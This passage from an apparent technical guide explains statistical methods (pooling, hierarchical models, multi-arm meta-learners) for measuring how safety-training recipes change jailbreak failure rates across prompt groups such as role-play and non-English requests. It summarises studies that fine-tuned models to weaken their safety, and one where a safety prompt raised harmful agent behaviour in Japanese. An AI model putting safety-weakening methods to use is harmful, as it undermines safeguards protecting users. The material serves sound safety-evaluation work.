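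Templates still matter if the recipe works on some and not others, because the values of D within a template are then correlated. With 20 templates of 20 prompts each, a correlation of 0.1 would raise the standard error from 1.8 to 3.1 points. A simple way to allow for this is to average D within each template and calculate the standard error from the 20 averages.

Regression software can do the same job, but the developer has to specify the right terms. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends a regression with a fixed effect for each language model and random effects for each cluster of questions and for each question within a cluster. The question term represents the pairing, and leaving it out loses most of the precision gained by sharing the questions. But the formula has no term for a language model that does better in some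 clusters than in others. A developer who wants to generalise to new templates should add one, or the standard errors will be too small.

If nobody recorded the templates, an algorithm can look for similar prompts. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) clusters prompts by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), assumes that the success rate is the same for every prompt in a cluster, and gives each cluster equal weight. This weighting changes the quantity being estimated, because ten paraphrases of one request together count no more than a single unusual request.

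### Testing whether the effects differ between groups

Group effects always look different, because each one includes some noise. Suppose another of the nine recipes has these estimated effects, each with a standard error of 1.8 points:

| Group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Direct requests in English | −11 |
| Direct requests in other languages | −7 |
| Role-play | −14 |
| Code or data formats | −8 |
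| Dual-use questions | −10 |

The recipe's mean effect is −10 points. To test whether the true effects differ, the developer compares the spread of the estimates with their standard errors:

Q = Σ (group estimate − mean)² / (standard error)² = (1 + 9 + 16 + 4 + 0) / 3.24 = 9.3

If the true effects were all equal, Q would average 4, one less than the number of groups, and would reach 9.3 or more by chance about 5.5% of the time. The evidence that this recipe's effects differ between groups is therefore suggestive but just short of the usual 5% threshold. With separate prompts for each arm and a standard error of 2.5 points, Q would be 4.8, close to the average expected if the effects were equal. In the sparse design, where the standard error is 7.9 points, noise alone would usually produce a larger spread than the one seen here.

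The recipe from the first section, which lowers failures by 10 points in one group and raises them by 10 in another, would have a Q of 62. A grid of this size easily detects reversals like that, but it often misses smaller differences. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, the test finds a significant difference only about 37% of the time, and it would need 1,600 prompts per group to reach 80%. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that a recipe works equally well in every group.

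Checking which groups have individually significant effects doesn't show whether the effects differ between groups. If each effect has a standard error of 1.8 points, an effect of −4 is significant and an effect of −3 is not, but the two differ by only 1 point, with a standard error of 2.5. A significant Q can also result from the choice of scale, since a recipe that halves the odds of failure in every group has unequal effects in percentage points if the groups had different failure rates to begin with.

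### Partial pooling

The role-play estimate of −14 is the most extreme of the five, and part of the reason is probably luck. *Partial pooling* corrects for this by pulling each estimate towards the recipe's mean:

pooled estimate = mean + w × (group estimate − mean)

w = (true spread)² / ((true spread)² + (standard error)²)

The true spread is the standard deviation of the real effects between groups. The five estimates have a variance of 7.5, and noise accounts for 3.24 of it. The remaining 4.3 implies a true spread of about 2 points. The weight is then 4/(4 + 3.24), or 0.55, and the role-play estimate becomes

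−10 + 0.55 × (−14 + 10) = −12.2

If the true spread is 2 points and the true effects are roughly normally distributed, the pooled estimate's standard error is 1.3 points instead of 1.8. In the sparse design, the weight would be only 0.06, so an estimate of −14 would become −10.2. The pooled estimates would then be nearly the same for every group, because the data couldn't distinguish the groups' effects.

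Five groups are too few to estimate the true spread well. In this example, its 95% interval runs from 0 to 7.7 points. The pooled role-play effect would be −10 if the spread were 0 and −13.8 if it were 7.7. A Bayesian hierarchical model averages over the plausible values of the spread instead of choosing one.

Pooling distorts an estimate most when the group is small and its true effect differs from the other groups'. Suppose the test also has 25 prompts in a language missing from the recipe's training data. The baseline fails on 2 of them and the recipe's model on 5, an effect of +12 points. If the paired differences have the same variance as before, the standard error is 7.2 points and the group's own estimate gets a weight of 0.07. The pooled estimate is −8.4 points, which makes a possible harm look like a clear benefit.

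Three extra failures don't prove harm either. But the unpooled estimate is nearly three standard deviations from the pooling model's prediction, which is a good reason to collect more prompts in that language. If 400 prompts still gave an effect of +12, the estimated spread between groups would rise to about 9 points, and pooling would barely change the estimate. Until then, the developer should report the raw counts next to the pooled estimates. Pooling only groups where similar effects are plausible also helps. For example, the effect on wrongful refusals of harmless prompts shouldn't be pulled towards the mean effect on failures on harmful ones, since a recipe that makes a model refuse more will often increase wrongful refusals while reducing failures on harmful prompts.

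### Hierarchical models for evaluation data

Researchers have built several models of this kind for AI evaluations, and these differ in what they pool. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, pool one AI model's success rates across tasks. To illustrate the benefit, they compare two AI models on three tasks. One model is truly better by 2.5 points on the smallest task, which has 200 questions, and the two are equal on the others. An ordinary interval for the average difference included zero, but the hierarchical model's interval did not.

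That example is weaker than it looks, because the priors in effect assumed that one model was better. Each model's prior carried as much weight as 4,000 answers, and the priors were centred on 50% for model A and 52.5% for model B. A developer who did the same with a favoured recipe would learn little from the test. The basic version of the researchers' statistical model also treats the two models' results as independent, so it makes no use of pairing. Pooling the paired differences between recipes avoids this.

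*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) pools data across subdomains within a domain and treats the domains as independent. A developer could do the same to pool data across types of jailbreak but keep it separate from data on dual-use questions. The method also uses a range of priors instead of one, so the reader can see how much a conclusion depends on the choice of prior.

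The statistical model closest to what a developer needs comes from a trial with human participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared people who could use a language model with people who had only the internet, across five laboratory tasks. The researchers fitted one set of statistical models with a separate effect for each task and another with partial pooling across tasks. They chose between them by cross-validation, which tests how well each one predicts data left out of the fitting. Developers can do the same with prompt groups, although cross-validation on a test dominated by large groups gives little evidence about whether pooling is safe for a small one.

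### What published grids show

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, applied six fine-tuning methods to four open models and tested the fine-tuned models on 1,900 unsafe questions in ten categories. In the main experiment, they tried to make the models less safe. The most effective methods produced similar patterns across categories, with high failure rates on malware and fraud, for instance, and lower ones on legal questions. The researchers attribute this pattern to the training data. Training on a second set of harmful examples supports this, because it produced a different pattern. The first set made the models worse on financial advice and the second barely did, although both contained examples of it.

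The similarity between methods is weaker evidence than the difference between datasets. The methods looked similar where failure rates were close to their upper limit, which left them little room to differ. Some categories are also small, with sizes ranging from 56 to 484 questions. With 56 questions, failure rates near 50% and a correlation of 0.5 between the two methods' results, the methods could differ by 13 points by chance, so a moderate real difference would be easy to miss.

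Training can also affect two starting models differently even if they end up with similar failure rates. Before training, Gemma 2 failed on 2% of the questions and Mistral on 53%. If both end up at the same rate in a category, training has changed Gemma far more.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to restore safety, but on only two of the models. The category patterns were again similar across methods but changed with the dataset. On Gemma 2, several methods meant to restore safety made the model less safe when the earlier attempt to weaken its safety had failed. Developers can therefore expect larger differences between prompt groups when recipes use different data than when only the training algorithm changes.

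A grid with more direct evidence on safety recipes comes from Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*. They trained four base models with six procedures each and tested every model on harmful requests in several forms, including changes of writing style and translations. Two of the procedures were fine-tuning on safety examples and fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning. Their failure rates were:

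| Base model | Writing styles, safety examples | Writing styles, reasoning | Other languages, safety examples | Other languages, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 31.9% | 52.7% | 50.3% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.2% | 46.0% | 52.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.0% | 39.6% | 15.5% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.9% | 26.0% | 15.6% | 21.6% |

On Llama-2 and Mistral, the safety examples worked better against changes of style, and the reasoning examples worked better in other languages. On the two newer Llama models, the safety examples worked better in both groups. The reversals in the language group are 20 and 25 points, which is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. They also appear on two base models, so an unlucky training run is a less likely explanation. The best procedure for a group of prompts can therefore also depend on the base model.

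A difference between two procedures can be confined to one group of prompts, as it was for two of the stronger procedures in the same grid. One was standard *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, and the other was a new version of DPO that weights the reasoning and the final answer separately. On Llama-2, their failure rates were within 3 percentage points of each other in every group except prompts in other languages, where standard DPO failed 26.4% of the time and the new version 4.1%. On the two newer Llama models, their failure rates in that group were within 1 point of each other.

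The most dramatic reported reversal involves an instruction rather than training. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten AI agents in a facility where an authority figure makes increasingly coercive demands. Some agents received a system prompt telling them to refuse harmful requests and protect others. Giving the prompt to all ten agents rather than none lowered an index of harmful group behaviour by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese.

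Each of those conditions had only 15 simulations. The evidence of harm in Japanese is modest (p = 0.038), but the evidence that the two effects differ is much stronger, because the gap between them is more than three times its standard error. Fukui had not predicted the reversal. A larger, preregistered experiment in 16 languages also found that the effect depended on language. Eight showed the expected benefit. The other eight are reported as showing "amplification or null effects", so harm may not have occurred in all eight.

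A bigger problem is that the index counts internal monologue, which is not a safety failure in itself. The index adds the share of messages with internal monologue to the share with sexual content, then subtracts the share with protective language, all counted by keywords. In Japanese, agents with the prompt produced more protective language, so the index must have risen because of internal monologue, sexual content or both. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the safety prompt was translated or stayed in English, and an English instruction in a Japanese conversation could have effects of its own.

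In Fukui's final study, the benefit in English appeared in all three model families, but the reversal in Japanese did not. The experiments are good evidence that a safety instruction can affect the same model differently in different languages. This gives developers a reason to treat each language as a separate prompt group, but it doesn't let them predict whether a training recipe will reduce or increase failures in Japanese.

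## Meta-learners when each prompt is answered by only some models

Testing every model on every prompt takes a lot of work when people have to produce each outcome, as in human grading. Audits can take much more. If an auditor spends a day on one scenario with one model, testing 200 scenarios on ten models takes 2,000 working days, while testing each scenario on a single model takes 200.

Sometimes the developer has to use existing data, such as production logs, and can't fill the gaps. On public comparison sites, users see two models' answers to their prompt and vote for the better one, so each vote is evidence about only those two models.

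Meta-learners replace the missing outcomes with predictions. In the formulas below, μ_k(x) is the failure rate of recipe k on prompts with features x, μ_0(x) is the baseline's, and r_k(x) and r_0(x) are the propensities for recipe k and the baseline. A hat marks an estimate, so μ̂_k(x) is an outcome model's prediction. As before, the standard errors leave out variation between training runs.

### Separate outcome models: the T-learner

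The T-learner's estimate is the difference between the predictions of two separate outcome models:

τ̂_k(x) = μ̂_k(x) − μ̂_0(x)

Each outcome model learns only from its own arm's prompts. Suppose both are linear regressions, the test has n prompts, a share ρ_k of them goes to recipe k, and the noise has variance σ². The variance of recipe k's fitted coefficients is then about σ²/(nρ_k) times F⁻¹, where the matrix F holds the average products of the prompts' features. Random assignment makes F nearly the same in both arms. Because the arms answer different prompts, their errors are independent and the variances add:

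Var = (σ²/n) × (1/ρ_k + 1/ρ_0) × F⁻¹

With K recipes, a baseline and equal shares, each ρ is 1/(K + 1), and the variance becomes

2(K + 1)σ²/n × F⁻¹

If the developer adds arms without adding prompts, the variance therefore grows in proportion to the number of arms. Within a single prompt group, F is 1. In the role-play group, n is 400 and the average of the two arms' variances is 0.125, so the standard error is 7.9 points with ten arms, whereas it would be 3.5 with two.

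As with training runs, the baseline should get three times as many prompts as each recipe. Giving the baseline 100 of the 400 prompts and each recipe about 33 lowers the standard error to 6.6 points.

### One outcome model for every arm: the S-learner

The S-learner fits a single outcome model to all the data, with the arm as one more feature. The developer then asks that model for two predictions, changing only the arm:

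τ̂_k(x) = μ̂(x, t_k) − μ̂(x, t_0)

The T-learner's variance grows with the number of arms, but Acharki and colleagues prove no such bound for the S-learner. In their simulations, the S-learner's error levelled off once there were enough arms, and they recommend it as a simple and reasonable choice when there are about ten or more.

The S-learner can do well with many recipes because it fits one model to all their responses. If long prompts cause more failures under every recipe, the model can learn this from all 2,000 responses instead of 200. Whether it also learns how the recipes differ depends on the prediction method. In an example with few treated units, Künzel and colleagues found that 97.5% of the trees in a random forest split on the treatment first, after which the S-learner worked just like a T-learner. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) warns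 that the model can instead overlook the treatment, since it is only one feature among many.

Sharing data can also erase the differences between groups. Suppose the single model is a regression with one term for each group and one for each arm, but no terms for combinations of the two. The model then estimates the recipe's effect from all five groups, which reduces the standard error from 7.9 to about 3.5 points, but it forces that effect to be the same in every group. For the recipe that lowers failures by 10 points on role-play and raises them by 10 on dual-use questions, the S-learner would estimate an effect near zero in both.

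### Substitute outcomes: the M-, DR- and X-learners

A second approach is to calculate a substitute for the missing difference between two outcomes on each prompt. Statisticians call this substitute a *pseudo-outcome*, written Z here. Z can be far from the true difference on any one prompt, but its average over prompts with features x equals τ_k(x) if the quantities used to calculate it are correct. The developer then uses any prediction method to regress Z on the prompts' features, and the fitted function is the estimated effect.

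The *M-learner* uses only the observed outcome and the propensities. Let T be the arm that answered the prompt, and let 1{…} equal 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise:

Z = 1{T = t_k} × Y / r_k(x) − 1{T = t_0} × Y / r_0(x)

With ten equal arms, a failure by recipe k's model counts as +10, a failure by the baseline counts as −10, and everything else counts as zero.

The *DR-learner*, short for doubly robust, starts from the T-learner's prediction and uses the propensities to correct its errors:

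Z = μ̂_k(x) − μ̂_0(x) + 1{T = t_k} × (Y − μ̂_k(x)) / r_k(x) − 1{T = t_0} × (Y − μ̂_0(x)) / r_0(x)

Z has the right average if either the propensities or the outcome models are correct. In a randomised sparse test, the developer knows the propensities, so a poor outcome model can add noise but can't bias the result.

The *X-learner* uses outcome models and no propensities. Künzel and colleagues designed it for two arms, with a large control group and a small treated group in mind. In the version that Acharki and colleagues propose for many arms, Z depends on which arm answered:

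- Recipe k: Z = Y − μ̂_0(x)
- The baseline: Z = μ̂_k(x) − Y
- Another recipe l: Z = μ̂_k(x) − μ̂_0(x) + μ̂_l(x) − Y

When recipe k's model or the baseline answered the prompt, the formula uses the observed outcome and predicts the missing one. When another recipe's model answered, it predicts both outcomes, and the last two terms subtract the prediction error for that other recipe.

The table shows the values of Z for a role-play prompt when the outcome models correctly predict 20% for the baseline and 10% for every recipe.

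| Arm that answered, and result | M | DR | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe k, failure | +10 | +8.9 | +0.8 |
| Recipe k, safe | 0 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| Baseline, failure | −10 | −8.1 | −0.9 |
| Baseline, safe | 0 | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| Another recipe, failure | 0 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Another recipe, safe | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

All three columns average −0.1, the true effect of −10 points. The X-learner's values are much smaller because it never divides by a propensity, but this makes it depend on its outcome models. Suppose the outcome model for recipe k wrongly predicts 20%, so the recipe seems to have no effect, while the other predictions are right. The X-learner corrects this error only on the tenth of prompts that recipe k answered, so it gives an average effect of −1 point, while the DR-learner gives −10.

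### Why the coding of failures matters

The M-learner's standard error can more than double depending on whether the developer records failures or safe answers as 1, even though this choice should change only the sign of the effect.

The problem doesn't arise if the developer gives exactly 40 prompts in the group to each arm, as in the sparse design used so far. The average of the M-learner's Z then equals the difference between two observed failure rates. But if software assigns each prompt independently, with a probability of 0.1 for each arm, the number of prompts per arm varies around 40 with a standard deviation of 6, while the M-learner's formula still divides by 40.

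If the baseline happens to get 46 prompts, about 9.2 of its answers will be failures, and the M-learner will estimate a failure rate of 9.2/40, or 23%, instead of 20%. If safe answers count as 1 instead, there will be about 36.8 of them, and the estimated rate of safe answers will be 36.8/40, or 92%, instead of 80%. The error is four times as large because safe answers are four times as common.

The variance of Z in the role-play group gives the standard errors. With failures coded as 1, it is 0.1/0.1 + 0.2/0.1 − 0.1² = 2.99. With safe answers coded as 1, it is 0.9/0.1 + 0.8/0.1 − 0.1² = 16.99. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives:

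| Learner | Variance of Z | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| M, failure coded as 1 | 2.99 | 8.6 points |
| M, safe answer coded as 1 | 16.99 | 20.6 points |
| DR, correct outcome models | 2.50 | 7.9 points |
| T | – | 7.9 points |

The coding doesn't affect the DR-learner, which weights only the gap between the outcome and the prediction. That gap is the same size either way. Even a crude outcome model gives most of the benefit. If it predicts 15% for both arms, the DR-learner's standard error is 8.0 points. A developer who prefers the M-learner can get the same protection by using the share of the group's prompts that each arm actually received instead of the planned propensity, which makes the result the same as the T-learner's.

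Better outcome models don't reduce the DR-learner's error much further. Suppose a feature such as prompt length splits the role-play group into two equal parts, the baseline fails on 35% of prompts in one part and 5% in the other, and the recipe halves both rates. An outcome model that uses this feature lowers the standard error only from 7.9 to 7.5 points, since most of the noise comes from not knowing which prompts within each part will fail.

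### Estimating all the effects at once: the R-learner

The *R-learner* first estimates m(x), the average failure rate over all the arms for prompts with features x. The developer then looks for the K effect functions that best explain why each outcome differs from that average, by minimising the sum over prompts of

[Y − m̂(x) − Σ_k (1{T = t_k} − r̂_k(x)) × τ_k(x)]²

Any prediction method that accepts weights can solve this problem when there are two arms. With more arms, the method must fit the effects together, and Acharki and colleagues used linear formulas to model them.

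They also describe the problem as non-identifiable, meaning that different sets of effects would fit the data equally well, but their appendix shows only that a solution exists and that their argument can't prove it is unique. When every propensity is above zero, the solution is unique with enough data, because the matrix that must be invertible has a determinant equal to the product of all the propensities. In the role-play group with 40 prompts per arm, the R-learner has one solution, the same as the T-learner's.

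The simulations also suggest that the R-learner's high error comes more from poor estimates of m(x) and the propensities than from the lack of a unique solution. When Acharki and colleagues gave it the true m(x) and true propensities in a randomised example, its error was 0.010, the same as that of a T-learner with linear regression. When it used estimates instead, its error rose to between 0.07 and 0.14.

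### What the error bounds imply

Acharki and colleagues also derive upper bounds on the variance of the M-, DR- and X-learners, for the case where the last step is a linear regression. Let r_min be the smallest propensity, C the largest absolute value of the average outcome (at most 1 for failure rates), and err_t the mean squared error of arm t's outcome model. Leaving out constants that depend on the features, the bounds in the paper's appendix are:

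- M: 4(4C² + σ²) / r_min^(1+ε)
- DR: 4(err_k + err_0 + σ²) / r_min^(1+ε) + 4(err_k + err_0)
- X: 4[err_k + err_0 + ((K − 1)²/4) × Σ_{l≠k} err_l] + σ²

Here ε is an arbitrarily small positive number, and dividing each bound by n gives the bound on the variance. (The paper prints C instead of C² in the first bound, an apparent slip that changes nothing when C is 1.)

The paper's main theorem leaves out the σ² terms, which can mislead readers about the DR-learner. Without these terms, the bound for the DR-learner falls to zero when the outcome models are perfect, but including them keeps it at or above 40σ² for ten equal arms. In the calculation for the role-play group, the DR-learner likewise had a standard error of 7.9 points even with correct outcome models.

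If the outcome models are perfect, the X-learner's formula reduces to σ² and doesn't include the propensity. In the role-play group, this would give a standard error of about 1.6 points. But a developer with perfect outcome models could calculate the effect exactly by subtracting one prediction from the other. In practice, the outcome models have to be fitted to the same sparse data. If they are separate linear regressions, their errors carry over in full to the X-learner, which gives exactly the same estimate as the T-learner. Acharki and colleagues' results for linear regression show this, with an error of 0.010 for both learners.

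An upper bound only limits how large an error can get, so comparing two bounds doesn't show which method is more accurate. For example, the X-learner was among the most accurate methods in the simulations, even though its bound for nine recipes multiplies the summed errors of nine outcome models by 16, not counting the factor of 4 in front.

### Experiments with ten and thirteen treatments

Acharki and colleagues compared the learners on three datasets with known true effects. The first was a randomised experiment with 2,000 simulated units and ten treatment levels, in which the outcome and the effect were both linear. The second had 10,000 units, ten levels, a nonlinear relationship, and treatment assignment that depended on the units' features. The third came from a physical simulation of about 10,000 geothermal wells with 13 possible lengths, in which longer wells tended to have larger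 fractures.

The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimated effects, averaged over treatment levels, when the learners use either XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees) or random forests for prediction. The DR- and X-learners appear twice because they can take their outcome models from either the T-learner or the S-learner.

| Learner | Linear, XGBoost | Linear, forest | Curved, XGBoost | Curved, forest | Wells, XGBoost | Wells, forest |
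|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.065 | 0.041 | 0.183 | 0.286 | 0.172 | 0.157 |
| S | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.176 | 0.306 | 0.101 | 0.218 |
| M | 1.25 | 1.22 | 1.61 | 1.58 | 1.04 | 0.898 |
| DR, T models | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.168 | 0.304 | 0.148 | 0.164 |
| DR, S models | 0.063 | 0.068 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.097 | 0.203 |
| X, T models | 0.063 | 0.045 | 0.167 | 0.302 | 0.142 | 0.173 |
| X, S models | 0.033 | 0.061 | 0.172 | 0.332 | 0.094 | 0.211 |

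The M-learner performed worst in every column. On the linear data, assuming that no treatment had any effect would have given an error of about 0.36, less than a third of the M-learner's. Its error was so large partly because the tree methods fitted the noise in its large pseudo-outcomes. With linear regression, its error on the same data was 0.20.

Among the other learners, the choice of prediction method often mattered more than the choice of learner. On the curved data, errors ranged from 0.167 to 0.183 with XGBoost and from 0.286 to 0.332 with forests. The S-learner beat the T-learner in every XGBoost column but did worse than it in two of the three forest columns. With linear regression on a randomised version of the curved data, the S-learner's error was 0.662 and the T-learner's was 0.113, probably because the S-learner had to use one formula for the response to every level, while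 the T-learner could fit each level separately.

Acharki and colleagues also varied the number of treatments on the curved data, averaging over ten simulated datasets for each number. With XGBoost, the T-learner got worse as treatments were added, while the S-learner stabilised, as did DR- and X-learners that used S-learner outcome models. Acharki and colleagues therefore recommend S-learner outcome models for the DR- and X-learners when there are more than about ten treatments. DR- and X-learners built on T-type outcome models also got worse as treatments were added. With 20 or more treatments, these versions did worse than the plain T-learner if their outcome models included a correction for biased assignment.

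Wrong propensities and wrong outcome models affected the learners differently. On the randomised linear data with XGBoost, wrong propensities raised the M-learner's error from 1.25 to 3.86 and the DR-learner's from 0.063 to 0.145. The X-learner's error stayed at 0.033 because it doesn't use propensities. Wrong outcome models raised the DR-learner's error to 0.811 and the X-learner's to 0.304, which is only slightly lower than the error from assuming no effects at all.

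Wan, Tanioka and Shimokawa (2025), in *Causal Rule Ensemble Approach for Multi-Arm Data*, ran simulations with three to five arms and got a different result for the R-learner, which was the most accurate meta-learner when the effects were linear. The S- and X-learners did best when the effects were stepwise or curved, and the M-learner was again poor. Accuracy generally fell as the number of arms grew, even from three to five.

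Real logs can be harder than any of these simulations. *Estimating Treatment Effects for Depression in Longitudinal Therapy Switching Settings* (2026) tested eight methods on data from patients who changed therapy, in which some treatment groups had few patients. Predicting the average outcome for everyone gave an error of 8.0. The S-, T- and X-learners had errors of about 15 and the DR-learner 28, while the three best methods had errors near 4. The paper attributes the large errors to kinds of patient that the data barely covered. A developer with production logs should therefore compare any meta-learner with a simple average on held-out data before trusting its estimates.

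### Ordered doses and unordered recipes

In all three of Acharki and colleagues' datasets, the treatments were ordered doses. Well length ran from 2,000 to 14,000 feet in steps of 1,000, and the simulated treatments were evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. An S-learner can use that order to get a good estimate for an 8,000-foot well from wells of 7,000 and 9,000 feet, even if the data include few 8,000-foot wells.

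Recipes, unlike doses, have no natural order. If the developer numbers them from 1 to 9 and uses the number as a feature, a decision tree can make a meaningless split between recipes 1 to 5 and recipes 6 to 9. Giving each recipe its own yes-or-no feature avoids this problem but leaves the S-learner without information about which recipes are similar. It can still use all the arms to learn which prompts are difficult, but it can't use recipes 3 and 5 to estimate the effect of recipe 4, as it could with neighbouring doses. Its stable error with many doses is therefore weak evidence that it would stay accurate with many recipes, especially because none of these experiments involved safety training.

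A developer who already has a full grid, in which every model answered every prompt, could test this by hiding nine of every ten outcomes, fitting each learner to the rest, and comparing its estimates with those from the full grid. Repeating the test with different outcomes hidden would show whether the learners differ by more than chance would produce.

### Describing recipes by their ingredients

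Replacing each recipe's label with a description of what it contains is one way to let the outcome model learn from similar recipes. The description might record whether the recipe includes example refusals, how many tokens of safety data it uses, or whether it trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The model then predicts the failure rate from these features and the prompt's features.

Suppose eight arms cover all the combinations of three ingredients, including the baseline with none of them, and each arm answers 40 role-play prompts. The developer can estimate one ingredient's average effect by comparing the 160 prompts answered by arms that have it with the 160 answered by arms that don't. This gives a standard error of about 4.0 points, half that of a comparison between two arms. If the ingredients' effects simply add up, the standard error is 5.6 points for the effect of a recipe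 with two ingredients and 6.8 for a recipe with all three. The latter is not much better than the 7.9 points from comparing that recipe with the baseline directly.

The precision gained by sharing depends on the ingredients' effects adding up. Suppose two ingredients each lower the failure rate from 20% to 10%. For a recipe with both, adding the effects predicts a failure rate of 0%, while multiplying the ratios of the failure rates predicts 5%. If both ingredients fix the same prompts, the true rate would be 10%. Including terms for combinations lets the model account for this, but each extra term reduces the gain in precision.

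When several recipes are variants of one another, the developer can pull their estimated effects towards a common value instead of forcing them to be equal. *Shrinkage-Based Regressions with Many Related Treatments* (2025) does this for overlapping business interventions. In its simulation, the strength of the pull barely affected estimates for common treatments, but estimates for rare treatments had high variance when the pull was weak. The method works like partial pooling across prompt groups, except that it pools across recipes, and it can also hide an unusual recipe's effect.

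### Networks and rules that share data between arms

*Individualised Treatment Effects Estimation with Composite Treatments and Composite Outcomes* (Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes the *H-Learner*, a neural network for treatments that combine several components, such as the drugs that a heart-surgery patient receives together. With K yes-or-no components there are 2^K combinations, and many have little or no data. The H-Learner turns a combination of treatments and an outcome into a list of numbers. A second network takes that list and produces the weights of a third, which predicts the outcome from the patient's features. Training changes only the first two parts, so every patient's data helps shape the outcome models for all the combinations. Each combination still gets its own outcome model, as in a T-learner.

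In tests on synthetic data, usually with five treatments and two outcomes, the H-Learner was more accurate than versions of the S-learner, and its advantage grew as the data shrank. For a developer, the treatments would be a recipe's ingredients, and the outcomes could be unsafe answers and wrongful refusals. But Chauhan and colleagues generated the test data themselves, and one competing method did better on some treatments when it knew how they affected one another. (The same name refers to a different method in Liang, van der Laan and Alaa's *Hybrid Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025), which blends learners that model the outcomes with learners that model the effect directly.)

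Wan and colleagues' method shares simpler pieces, which a person can read. It calculates the M-learner's pseudo-outcomes for every treatment and fits decision trees to all of them together. Each branch of a tree becomes a rule, such as "role-play and longer than 200 words". A final regression gives every arm its own coefficient for each rule but either keeps a rule for all the arms or drops it for all of them. The effect of recipe k is then

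τ̂_k(x) = (b_k − b_0) + Σ_c (b_ck − b_c0) × rule_c(x)

where rule_c(x) is 1 if the prompt satisfies rule c, b_ck is that rule's coefficient in arm k, and b_k is the arm's intercept. (The full version also includes straight-line terms for the features.) If the coefficients for long role-play prompts are −0.12 in recipe A and −0.03 in recipe B, that rule makes A's predicted failure rate 9 points lower than B's.

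In simulations, the method was about as accurate as the best meta-learners, and usually more accurate when the effects were linear. The S- and X-learners were more accurate when the effects were curved. Because the rules come from the M-learner's pseudo-outcomes, a developer whose failures are rare should code failures, not safe answers, as 1. The method still needs data on each recipe, since the recipes share rules but have separate coefficients.

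### Predicting a ranking for each prompt from votes

The largest test of sharing data across models and prompts is *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit prompts and compare two models' answers. Frick and colleagues trained a language model to read a prompt and predict every model's score on that prompt without seeing any answers, whereas an ordinary leaderboard gives each model one score across all prompts.

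The scores follow the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard way to turn wins and losses into ratings. If θ_A(z) and θ_B(z) are the scores of models A and B on prompt z, then

P(B beats A on z) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ_A(z) − θ_B(z)))

The researchers built the predictor from a small open language model, replacing its final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a score for each of 130 models. They trained it on up to 1.5 million votes to maximize the probability it assigned to the observed votes. On 41,507 held-out comparisons, it predicted votes much better than the average leaderboard did, and its predictions improved with more data and larger networks.

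This approach helps most with rare kinds of prompt. Only 0.6% of submissions were SQL database queries. A stable ranking based on SQL votes alone would take 3,000 to 5,000 such votes, so the site would have to collect around a million votes in total. A safety developer has the same problem with a rare type of attack. In each of two test categories, Chinese and mathematics, averaging the trained model's predictions over 100 to 250 prompts gave a ranking close to the one calculated from that category's votes.

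Frick and colleagues also used the predictions to send each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. In January 2025 their best router scored 1389 on Chatbot Arena, and the best single model it could choose scored 1364. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of the time. The lead was 51 points when they compared each system's worst category. On LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with objective answers, the best router scored 59.3 and the best single model 59.2. The other routers scored lower than that model. Predicting people's preferences therefore helped more with winning votes than with answering correctly.

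Votes can also be misleading about safety, because someone who asks for help with a crime may vote for the model that provides it. Ratings are relative too, so a model can win even when both answers are unsafe. Chatbot Arena lets users mark both answers as bad, and one version of Prompt-to-Leaderboard uses these votes to give the scores an absolute reference point. Prompt-to-Leaderboard also shows how to replace votes with other outcomes. A developer could give the network one output per arm, train it to predict the probability of an unsafe answer, and use it as the outcome model in any of the learners above. But the invented sparse test has only 2,000 responses, less than a seven-hundredth of the number of votes used to train the largest Prompt-to-Leaderboard model, so a simple regression on a few prompt features would probably work better.

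### Recipes unlike any tested

None of these methods can reliably estimate the effect of a recipe with an ingredient that no model in the data was trained with. A T-learner has no data to fit that recipe's outcome model. An S-learner that uses recipe labels has no training examples with the new label, and Prompt-to-Leaderboard has no output for a model that received no votes. A model based on ingredients will produce an estimate, but it reflects only the recipe's other ingredients. The propensity for the new ingredient is zero on every kind of prompt, so the overlap assumption fails.

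Predictions are more likely to be accurate for a new combination of familiar ingredients, and the developer can check such predictions by leaving out one tested recipe at a time. The developer fits the outcome model to the remaining recipes, predicts the missing recipe's failure rate in each group, and compares the prediction with the measured rate. With nine recipes this gives only nine tests, however many prompts each model answered. Some of the errors will also come from variation between training runs, not from the outcome model.

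If the new recipe's model already exists, testing it is often easier than justifying a prediction. With 400 fresh role-play prompts, a developer could measure a failure rate of 10% with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Predictions are more useful before training, when they can help the developer decide which of many combinations to try next.

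## What separate pairwise comparisons cost

A developer with ten arms can analyse them two at a time, comparing recipe A with the baseline, then recipe B with the baseline, and so on, ignoring the other eight arms each time. To rank the recipes as well, the developer might compare all 45 pairs. In the sparse design, each comparison in the role-play group uses only 80 of the 400 prompts.

### The naive X-learner

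Acharki and colleagues study a formal version of this practice, which they call the naive X-learner. It fits one outcome model to recipe k's prompts and another to the baseline's, then uses each model to fill in the outcome that the other arm's prompts lack:

- Prompts that recipe k answered: Y − μ̂_0(x)
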